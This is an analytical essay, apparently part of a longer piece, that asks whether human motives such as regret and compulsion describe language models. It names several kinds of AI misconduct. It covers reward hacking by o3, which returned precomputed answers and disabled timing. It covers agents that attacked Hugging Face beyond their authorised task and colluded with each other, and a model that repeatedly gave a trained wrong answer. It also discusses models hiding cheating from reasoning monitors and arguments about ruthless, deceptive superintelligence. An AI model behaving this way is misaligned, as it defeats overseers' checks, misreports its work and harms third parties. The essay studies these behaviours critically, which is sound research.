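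Either way, these models don't behave as people do in Byrnes's theory. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1972 that people partly learn their own attitudes by watching what they do, much as an observer would. A model that cheats and then acts like a cheat fits Bem's description. But people also care what their behavior implies about them. Someone who cheats once will often find an excuse so that she can keep thinking of herself as honest, and Approval Reward would explain why. In the hacking experiments, the model's apparent self-image shaped what it learned, but nothing suggests that the model minded becoming a cheat or had the pride that protects people's self-image.

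### How deep the copy goes

An actor playing Aristotle can say that the Sun orbits the Earth without believing it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They had models take on characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, using several methods, from a simple prompt to extensive training. They then tested the models' behavior and used truth probes, which are small programs that read a network's internal activity and estimate whether it represents a statement as true.

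Prompting, examples in the conversation and ordinary fine-tuning changed what the models said but had very little effect on their internals. A method designed to instill a character had a modest effect, clearest in the larger model. Training that produced emergent misalignment caused a large shift that went well beyond the beliefs in question.

So a chatbot that expresses regret about its urges because a user's prompt invited it has probably changed little except its words. Training can make deeper changes, but of the methods Sturgeon and colleagues compared, nobody would want to use the one with the deepest effect. All of this concerns what a model represents as true, and a truth probe can't show whether a copied motive can be equally shallow or deep.

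### Byrnes's ruthless superintelligence

Byrnes is fairly relaxed about current language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 dialogue with an imaginary optimist, he says that these models imitate people, who mostly aren't ruthless, so the models aren't ruthless either. But he expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to lie and steal whenever that serves its ends, with no concern for whether anyone lives or dies.

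His argument builds on his earlier one about search. If language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and some other design will reach superintelligence through search. Modifying them to go far beyond human knowledge would also require adding search. In both cases, he argues, search makes the resulting system ruthless by default.

Byrnes illustrates this by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. The test is whether they have invented new sciences by the time the world is opened. Humanity has passed that test, since we got from 30,000 BC to linear algebra and a world economy without anyone handing us textbooks. Byrnes thinks that language models as we know them would fail, because they would need to keep their good new ideas and discard the bad ones. Their errors would pile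 up unless they had a standard for telling the two apart, but then they would be optimizing for that standard, and the influence of human text would gradually be diluted away.

To see how dilution might work, suppose that each round of new learning replaces 5 percent of what shapes the model's behavior. After 50 rounds, human text would account for about 8 percent, and after 100 rounds for less than 1 percent, though influence doesn't really divide into percentages.

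A reader objected that Byrnes was assuming a shallow kind of imitation, because humans invented writing and a perfect imitator of humans would invent it too. Byrnes replied that he considers the models' understanding deep, and that his claim is narrower. He says a model can imitate Joe, and can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory. But it can't imitate the process that turned the first Joe into the second, at least not well enough to apply it to a subject nobody has written about.

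Human inventors pursue goals very effectively, and most of them also have social instincts that keep them from being ruthless. The reader then asked the most important question for this dispute, whether a model could copy both traits and then let the copied decency govern what it learns next. Byrnes answered a related suggestion, that models with short memories could rely on good notes. He imagined a long line of clever people from before linear algebra existed, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. They would never invent linear algebra, because a person needs more than an hour to absorb that many unfamiliar concepts. This is convincing about notes, but it doesn't answer the reader's question about copied decency.

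Another reader thought it more than 50 percent likely that such AIs would turn out nice, because developers could keep training the model's character while it learns, and a decent character would interpret new experiences through its values, as people do. In the dilution example, if a fifth of each update were character training, its share would settle at 20 percent instead of shrinking to nothing. Nobody knows whether 20 percent would be enough to preserve the character if the rest of the training served a strong objective. Byrnes wanted more detail on how the updates would work, and he suspects that people who expect somebody to solve continual learning haven't noticed that the solution may also make AIs ruthless.

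A third exchange was about what it is like to lie. A reader argued that if he only pretended to care about his friends and exploited them when he could, it would go badly for him, because people are good at reading one another and keeping two stories straight takes effort. He suggested that training an AI among equally capable judges might therefore favor sincerity, as evolution did in us. Byrnes replied that keeping two stories straight is easy, as when we switch between discussing a television show's plot and discussing its actors and script. He thinks lying is draining because it is *emotionally* draining for people who aren't sociopaths. If he is right, the reader mistook an effect of human social instincts for a difficulty that any deceiver would face. The reader also argued that developers can inspect an AI's workings and rerun its choices, which they can't do with a friend. That argument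 doesn't depend on how lying feels, but Byrnes doubts that inspection would help much, since training against what it reveals also teaches an AI to hide it.

In a separate reply to the post, another reader questioned whether Approval Reward is what keeps people from scheming. It may be enough that babies enjoy smiles and then grow up among others of about the same ability, where they learn to cooperate sincerely. If so, Byrnes would be wrong about the cause in humans, but a superintelligence would still be a concern because it would have no human equals to learn this from.

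Byrnes also listed results that would confuse him, which makes his view easier to check than most. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a language model from scratch by reward alone, with no human text, and the model wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if heavy reward training turned a model's written reasoning into gibberish in every known language while the model stayed decent. He might be confused if reward training produced results that the base model would practically never reach, however cleverly one sampled from it. Using more computing power for reward training than for training on text wouldn't be enough to confuse him, since the text could still account for most of what the model does.

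Some weak evidence points the other way on that last point. Marks and colleagues report that training after the text stage grew substantially during 2025, and their impression, which they did not measure, is that the persona account predicted no worse. They find it plausible that the account will become much less useful in future. The reward-hacking study partly supports Byrnes, because fairly ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to spoil a model's character. It also partly supports his opponents, because the same rewards did far less damage when one sentence changed what the cheating implied. For now, forecasters have a real reason to consult human psychology about language models, because the models learn by imitating people. That reason weakens as a model learns more from its own successes, and nobody yet knows how fast.

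### How human-like a safe AI has to be

The dispute would matter less if an AI could be safe without being much like us. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training will leave AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would have no use for people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that AI motives may turn out rather alien, but he thinks safety requires less similarity to us than their argument assumes. An AI would need values very close to ours for us to be glad to see them imposed on the whole universe, but it may not need such values to reliably refuse to deceive people or seize power in the situations it actually meets.

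Like Pope, Carlsmith thinks that natural selection couldn't target a concept nobody had. A language model plausibly has concepts like honesty and helpfulness early on, so training can target them. Carlsmith concedes that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, and claims only that early understanding makes these concepts more likely to structure the AI's motives.

If he is right, it matters much less whether AIs have anything like the smoker's regret. A man who loves smoking and has never wished to stop is still safe in a fireworks factory as long as he never smokes there. Likewise, an AI that wants reward and feels nothing like shame about it could still be safe to employ if it would not cheat or grab power to get more. Developers wouldn't need to reproduce human guilt, and failing to find it in a model wouldn't by itself be alarming.

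Byrnes doubts that an AI's refusal to seize power would survive training. He expects training to turn rules against lying into rules against getting caught, and a rule against seizing power could change in the same way, whether the AI learned it from human text or elsewhere.

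## Testing a prediction about motives on actual models

A person who says "I hate that I smoke" and then lights a cigarette gives an observer two reasons to call her craving ego-dystonic. The observer also assumes that the craving made her light it and that she would take a pill to be rid of it. In smokers these things often go together, so people seldom separate them. They may come apart in a language model, so anyone who predicts that a model has an urge it disowns should test four claims:

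1. **The model says it disapproves of what it does.** Its answers are evidence for this if the question really asks about disapproval and the answer stays the same when someone rewords it.
2. **It acts against what it says.** Researchers need the statement and the act from the same situation, because a model that condemns cheating in general may not regard a particular shortcut as cheating.
3. **An internal state drives the act.** Researchers have to change the state and see whether the behavior changes, since a state that only accompanies the behavior could be a side effect.
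4. **It would remove the tendency if it could.** The best evidence would be a real choice, such as whether to undergo further training that would weaken the tendency.

The first claim does the least to settle the dispute over human intuitions. Byrnes expects language models to express regret because they imitate people. On the persona account, they would also express regret, because a well-behaved assistant would. The fourth claim is more informative. On Byrnes's theory, an agent trained by reward alone would keep its tendencies unless they interfered with its other aims, as the gambler's did. If a model chose to give up a tendency, researchers would still have to check whether it would do so when the tendency didn't interfere with its other aims.

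### An answer the model calls wrong

The case that looks most like a compulsion comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model's testing and behavior. During training, the model was solving a geometry problem and reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but it wrote that the answer was 48. Several times it corrected the mistake and then wrote 48 again. It wrote protests in capital letters and suggested that a demon had possessed it. It then derived 24 once more but gave 48 as its final answer.

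Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems that had a wrong answer in the training data. Here, the training process had mistakenly given the model more reward for 48, so it had learned to answer 48 on this problem, while its general skill at algebra still produced 24.

The researchers also traced the answer to a "say 48" feature inside the model, a pattern of internal activity associated with giving that answer. The feature was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which describes a model's internal activity in words, produced the explanation that "the standard answer is 48". The evidence would be stronger if switching the feature off made the 48s disappear, but the cause is still better documented here than in most such cases.

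The model clearly acted against what it said. But it said that 48 was incorrect, which is a judgment about arithmetic. A person who keeps typing an old password also knows it's wrong, but we wouldn't say she disowns a desire to type it.

The conflict between two answers doesn't by itself explain the distress. The model may have imitated the way exasperated people write when they repeat a mistake. Anthropic did find a feature representing panic and anxiety that was active during answer thrashing and, by its estimate, in about 0.5 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. But the feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Another feature, related to frustration, was active when the model got stuck on an integral and kept returning to "I = I". These features suggest that the distressed words reflect something inside the model, but they don't show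 that panic made it write 48.

When Anthropic interviewed the model before release, one instance said that if it had experiences at all, being dragged away from an answer it knew to be right might well be unpleasant. The model also distinguished between parts of its character imposed by others and parts that seemed authentically its own, which is close to the distinction between ego-dystonic and ego-syntonic desires. However, the interviewers had shown some instances a draft of the system card, so an instance could have learned about answer thrashing and its cause from the draft.

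The interviews offer little support for the fourth claim. The requests Anthropic lists are for things like memory, a voice in decisions and the ability to refuse some conversations. The model was also concerned about changes to its values during training. A model with that concern might turn down the equivalent of the smoker's pill, even for a tendency it complained about.

Anthropic discussed answer thrashing again in its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Answer Thrashing*, a set of third-party notes on that card, the behavior appeared in about 0.01 percent of transcripts, about 70 percent less often than in Opus 4.6. The notes also report that, averaged over 40 examples, signals for stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first gave the wrong answer and stayed high until it recovered, while signals for calm and contentment fell. If the rise began only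 with the first wrong answer, it is more likely a reaction to the mistake than its cause, though it could still help prolong the thrashing.

### Cheating that the model knows is unwanted

METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and a test compared the program's output with the correct answer. Instead of doing the calculation, o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the test had already computed. The code also disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

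METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so it wasn't always aware that it was cheating.

o3 was asked about the user's wishes, not its own, so its answer doesn't establish the natural human description, that it knew better and couldn't help itself. A burglar also knows that the homeowner doesn't want him to take the television. METR reports that models claim they would never cheat in this way, which comes closer to disapproval, but such general claims are easy to make and may not extend to the task at hand.

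For one task, METR added four instructions to the prompt and ran o3 twenty times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. The fourth instruction presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. Human testers could earn money for high scores on METR's tasks, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. METR adds that the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

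Ordinary reinforcement explains much of this. Training rewards whatever gets a high score, and METR's tests probably resemble the settings where o3 learned to get high scores more than the settings where it learned to follow instructions. The model gets no reward for its score on METR's tests, so its cheating is likely a habit from training. METR also considers whether a model might see the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. The result with the scientists counts somewhat against this explanation, but METR thinks o3 could probably tell that the scenario was contrived.

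Nothing in the example suggests that o3 struggled. A comment in its code, beside the line that returns the stolen answer, reads "shortcut path – nothing else to do". Claude Opus 4.6 resisted its wrong answer over many lines, but o3 presented its cheat as neat engineering. There is strong evidence that o3 knew what users wanted and did something else, but only weak evidence that it had an urge it would rather not have had.

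### Slot machines and chasing losses

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30 percent chance of winning, and a win paid back three times the bet, so a model lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. It started with $100 and could stop at any time. In some games it had to bet $10 each round, and in others it could choose any bet from $5 to $100. The researchers combined each betting rule with 32 versions of the prompt and ran each combination 50 times per model.

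All six models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own bets. Bankruptcy rates were between 0 and 3.1 percent with fixed bets and between about 5 and 72 percent with variable ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest increase, from 0.4 to 72.3 percent. The models also appeared to chase losses. A loss makes even a fixed bet a larger share of the remaining money, since $10 is 10 percent of $100 but 11 percent of $90. After a loss, this share rose by about 10 percent with fixed bets, but by 58 percent with variable bets because the models were taking on more risk.

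In a second experiment, models could exit safely or choose among three losing gambles. Asking them to set their own goals raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 percent, while telling them to maximize reward had no clear effect. Counting only goals they stated outright, models also kept raising their goals in 25 to 37 percent of games with the goal-setting prompt and almost never without it.

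Lee and colleagues chose these measures to match clinical signs of pathological gambling, but they use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of behavior and make no claim about craving or withdrawal. They also didn't measure whether a model wished to stop. So even if the comparison with gamblers is sound, it doesn't show that these models are unwilling addicts in Frankfurt's sense.

One plainer explanation is that a player who stays longer at a losing game is more likely to go broke. When Llama had to keep the same stake, it usually quit after its first loss. When it could choose a new stake each round, it played about 16 rounds and went bankrupt 85 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. A player with a target also has a reason to make large bets. Someone with $100 who wants $200 has a 30 percent chance of getting there with a single $50 bet, and still has $50 if she loses. If she always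 bets $10, her chance of reaching $200 before going broke is only about 25 percent. So a model that is trying to reach a target may make large bets without anything like a craving. This doesn't explain why the model would then raise its target, and raising it looks more like what human gamblers do.

The models may instead have been imitating gamblers. To check, Lee and colleagues added a sample game to the prompt in which the player kept raising the stakes. Bankruptcy rose in only one of six comparisons, so they conclude that imitation explains little of the difference. This is good evidence that the models weren't just copying the latest example. It is weaker evidence that they weren't imitating the many stories of ruined gamblers in their training data, because one more example might not change the behavior of a model already trained on those stories.

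The researchers also looked for internal causes in two models whose workings they could inspect. They found a pattern of activity that partly predicted how aggressively a model would bet, but strengthening it did not change the bets. They then built a second pattern by comparing rounds in which the model bet boldly for its situation with rounds in which it bet cautiously. Adding this pattern raised the bets more than adding random patterns of the same size did, and removing it lowered the bets.

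The second result supports the claim that an internal state affects the betting. It doesn't show that this state is a desire to gamble, because the researchers defined the pattern by the betting itself. The pattern could partly represent a tendency to write large numbers. In Gemma, Google's model, patterns from one game often affected choices in another, which makes that explanation less likely.

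### Knowing what to do and doing something else

Researchers call it a "knowing-doing gap" when a model works out the right action and then takes another. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures this gap by having models choose among several options whose average rewards they don't know. A standard rule scores each option by adding its average reward so far to a bonus if the model has tried it only a few times. For example, an option with an average of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.1 scores 0.7, while a less familiar option with an average of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.4 scores 0.9, so the model should choose the second. The models' written calculations identified the right option 89 percent of the time. The study then counted separately how often the models chose that option and how often they chose the best one they had already tried instead.

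The model may only be bad at turning its calculation into an action, though to a person this looks like weakness of will, as when a dieter explains the diet correctly and then orders cake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a model may describe a correct algorithm and then fail to carry it out, and that developers can avoid the problem by having ordinary software run the algorithm. Software like this would not help the dieter, because the dieter's failure comes from wanting the cake and not from difficulty in following the diet's instructions.

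Differences in training also affect the gap. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test to compare a 7-billion-parameter model trained to read research papers with a standard model of the same size. When its reasoning was correct, the paper-trained model chose the right option 50.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.6 percent for the standard model. But the paper-trained model reasoned correctly in only 16.5 percent of steps and the standard model in 13.7 percent, so a lack of willpower could not explain most of their failures.

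*STOCKTAKE* (2026) is designed to distinguish between a model losing money because it didn't know something and losing money because it didn't act on what it knew. The model manages a store's inventory for 26 weeks and has to infer hidden conditions from noisy weekly signs. Researchers often compare a model with an ideal player who can see everything, but that comparison can't separate the two kinds of failure. *STOCKTAKE* instead uses a comparison player with the same incomplete information as the model.

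Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) express this distinction mathematically in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that it is in a place where going up is worth 1 and going left is worth 0, and 10 percent sure that it is in a place where these values are reversed. Going up has an expected value of 0.9 and going left 0.1. If the agent goes left, its belief-action gap is 0.8, the expected value it loses by acting against its own beliefs. It loses another 0.1 because of its uncertainty, since knowing for certain where it was would have raised the expected value of its best move from 0.9 to 1.

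The researchers applied this to 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, as it moved through a small grid to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Letting the model reason before moving reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported, when asked, that a wall blocked its way, but chose to walk into it.

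There is no reason to think the model had an urge to hit walls, although a person who did this might be stubborn or self-destructive. Okcu and colleagues asked for the report separately, so the information may not have affected the move. Their figures for the gap also depend on values they inferred from the model's behavior. Those values predicted 45.2 percent of the moves the model made after reasoning in situations kept aside for testing, compared with about 25 percent for guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model was trying to do.

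### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

Investigators trying to explain a past incident usually can't control its conditions. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) asked, among other things, why they did it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

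AI tools labeled the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. The tools found that 97 wanted access to, or information about, the program that would score their test, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. They also found that 66 had a broader interest in credentials or infrastructure, 44 were exploring opportunistically, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. When the tools picked one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scoring for about 60 percent and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent.

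This makes sense given the test. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be broken into by the permitted method, so many agents could pass only by cheating. The agents also wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. Learning how the scoring worked was therefore useful to them.

However, the labels record what agents wrote, and an agent can write down a reason that didn't cause its action. METR says that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and were motivated by a broad hope of finding something interesting. METR had no time to inspect the labels in detail. The tools that produced the labels ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. METR found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so the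 labels may be too charitable.

Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorized only the test's own server. Another decided that what it saw was malicious and took no part. A third avoided a destructive step because of the ethical risk but continued in other ways. METR concludes that such hesitation very rarely limited what the agents did. Some agents therefore came close to expressing disapproval and acted anyway, and they made their statements while in the situation, unlike o3, which made general promises. But the report has no evidence about what internal state drove the agents or whether any of them would have wanted to lose the tendency.

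The agents also seemed loyal to one another. They were excited to find other agents, shared discoveries that didn't help their own tasks, and sometimes risked failing those tasks to get information for the group. One wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, but then decided to keep a promise to the others. If a person wrote this, we would suspect they wanted to be well thought of. But according to one researcher, the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. Several also believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose by helping the others. One of them wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

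METR couldn't test these explanations by rerunning the incident because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved. Nobody could give it a solvable task, or remove the other agents, to see whether it still broke the rules. The investigation also didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposed that future investigations examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior. Those findings would be better evidence about motives than more of the agents' stated reasons.

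### Questionnaires and self-reports

The questionnaires psychologists use to ask people about their own tendencies work badly on models. *ActTraitBench* (2026) notes that models tend to agree with statements, even ones that contradict each other, and often answer differently when they retake the same test. It also notes that a question may not measure the same trait in a model as in a person. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) adds that the questions are too transparent, because a model that can tell which trait a question is about can give the answer that suits an agreeable assistant.

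In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) checked whether the trouble came from using human questionnaires. He wrote 300 items about things language models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave them thirty times each to 25 models. The answers were consistent and fell into five stable traits. He then had 151 people and several AI judges rate 2,500 samples of the models' behavior.

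The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.40, for wordiness. The human and AI judges agreed with each other much better, at 0.51, so the models differed in ways that observers could detect. A model can therefore give steady, coherent answers about itself that barely predict how it behaves. On one trait, responsiveness, the self-descriptions matched the AI judges' ratings considerably better than the human ratings, which is a reason not to use one model to confirm another's self-description.

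Training can also teach a model how to talk about its inner life. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as though it had been trained to answer them. If so, its calm replies are no better evidence than another model's distressed ones.

### Whether models can look inward

Some experiments suggest that models have limited access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asked the model about its state. In some circumstances it answered accurately. The researchers warn that this situation is unnatural and that the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

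An injected concept might only make the model more likely to mention that concept, without the model detecting anything. *Latent Introspection* (2026) addresses this by injecting the concept during the first part of a conversation and removing it before asking the model about it. The visible text is identical either way, so it doesn't give away the answer. The responses still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where it says the injection was.

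These results rule out the view that everything a model says about itself is invented, but they don't show that a model knows why it did something. Reporting that the idea of bread is present is much easier than reporting that the number 48 came from a memorized answer rather than a calculation. People can report what is in their minds without knowing what caused it, as Byrnes did with his urge to reread his own posts.

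### Written reasoning and internal probes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can leave out the real cause of the answer, but investigators rely on it heavily because it often looks candid. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in test questions and found that when models used a hint, they usually didn't mention it in their reasoning.

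Okcu and colleagues found a different problem when they interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the text stated a decision explicitly, the choice had almost always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens (a few hundred words) earlier. Someone reading the reasoning would have thought the model was still deliberating when its preference was already stable. The text did affect the move, however. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision, the model's move followed the transplanted text.

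Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which a model could use a clue only by reasoning about it in writing. An automated monitor could almost always detect from this reasoning that the model was using the clue. An elaborate plan to cheat is therefore likely to leave traces in the text, but a simple learned habit, such as answering 48, might not. Many of the urges that people compare with addiction would be habits of this kind.

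Developers can also ruin this evidence by penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, because the model may then learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR warns against such penalties for the same reason that Byrnes warns about punishing an AI when it gets caught.

Internal probes don't rely on the model's words, but they have a similar weakness. Researchers can use a probe to predict something, such as anxiety or a risky bet, from activity that the model may not use to decide what to do. In the gambling study, the pattern that best revealed the risk had no effect on the bet. Okcu and colleagues likewise could reliably read information from internal states, but editing those states gave them little control over the model's move. So when a panic signal accompanies a strange action, researchers still need to test whether panic caused the action.

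### What a good test would include

A test of the compulsion story about Claude Opus 4.6 could begin with a written prediction that includes what result would count as failure. Lee and colleagues did this for one part of their gambling study. They expected their betting patterns to carry over between games and decided beforehand that at least eight of ten combinations had to behave as predicted. Only seven did, so the prediction failed. Without the threshold, they could easily have presented seven out of ten as a success.

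The rival explanation is that a wrong training label made the model answer 48 and that the model learned the exclamations from human writing. If so, thrashing should occur mainly on problems that the model can otherwise solve but that had wrong labels, and a model trained on correct labels should rarely thrash. If thrashing were just as common on correctly labeled problems, that would be evidence against this explanation.

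Researchers could then change the supposed causes one at a time. They might train two copies of a model on the same problems, with correct answers for one and some wrong answers for the other. In the copy that thrashes, they could suppress the feature for the memorized answer in some runs and the panic feature in others. If removing the panic calms the language but the model still answers 48, panic wasn't causing the answer. If the model answers 24 instead, that would suggest panic matters more than the label explanation allows. Suppressing a random feature of similar strength would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

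The test should also be repeated on a model with different training. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* ran the same scenarios on five models and found that o3 cheated by far the most, often even when the instructions forbade it. o1-preview came second, and Claude 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7. All five had learned from a lot of human writing, so that alone can't explain the differences. Later training is a likely cause, but the models also differ in size and design. A cleaner comparison would use copies of one model that differ only in how much reward training they received, or in whether their training text included stories of people fighting their own impulses. If a copy trained without those stories still gave the wrong answer but didn't complain of demons, the complaint probably came from the stories and the error from the reward.

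None of these steps shows whether the model would remove its habit of giving the memorized answer if it could. To test this, researchers could offer the model an edit that would actually weaken the habit, and then act on its choice. They could make the same offer when the habit doesn't lower the model's score, so that it has no practical reason to accept. They should also offer to remove a harmless habit, described in equally disapproving words, because models tend to agree to whatever they are asked. A model that accepts both offers is probably responding to the description, in which case its choice isn't evidence that it disowns the first habit.
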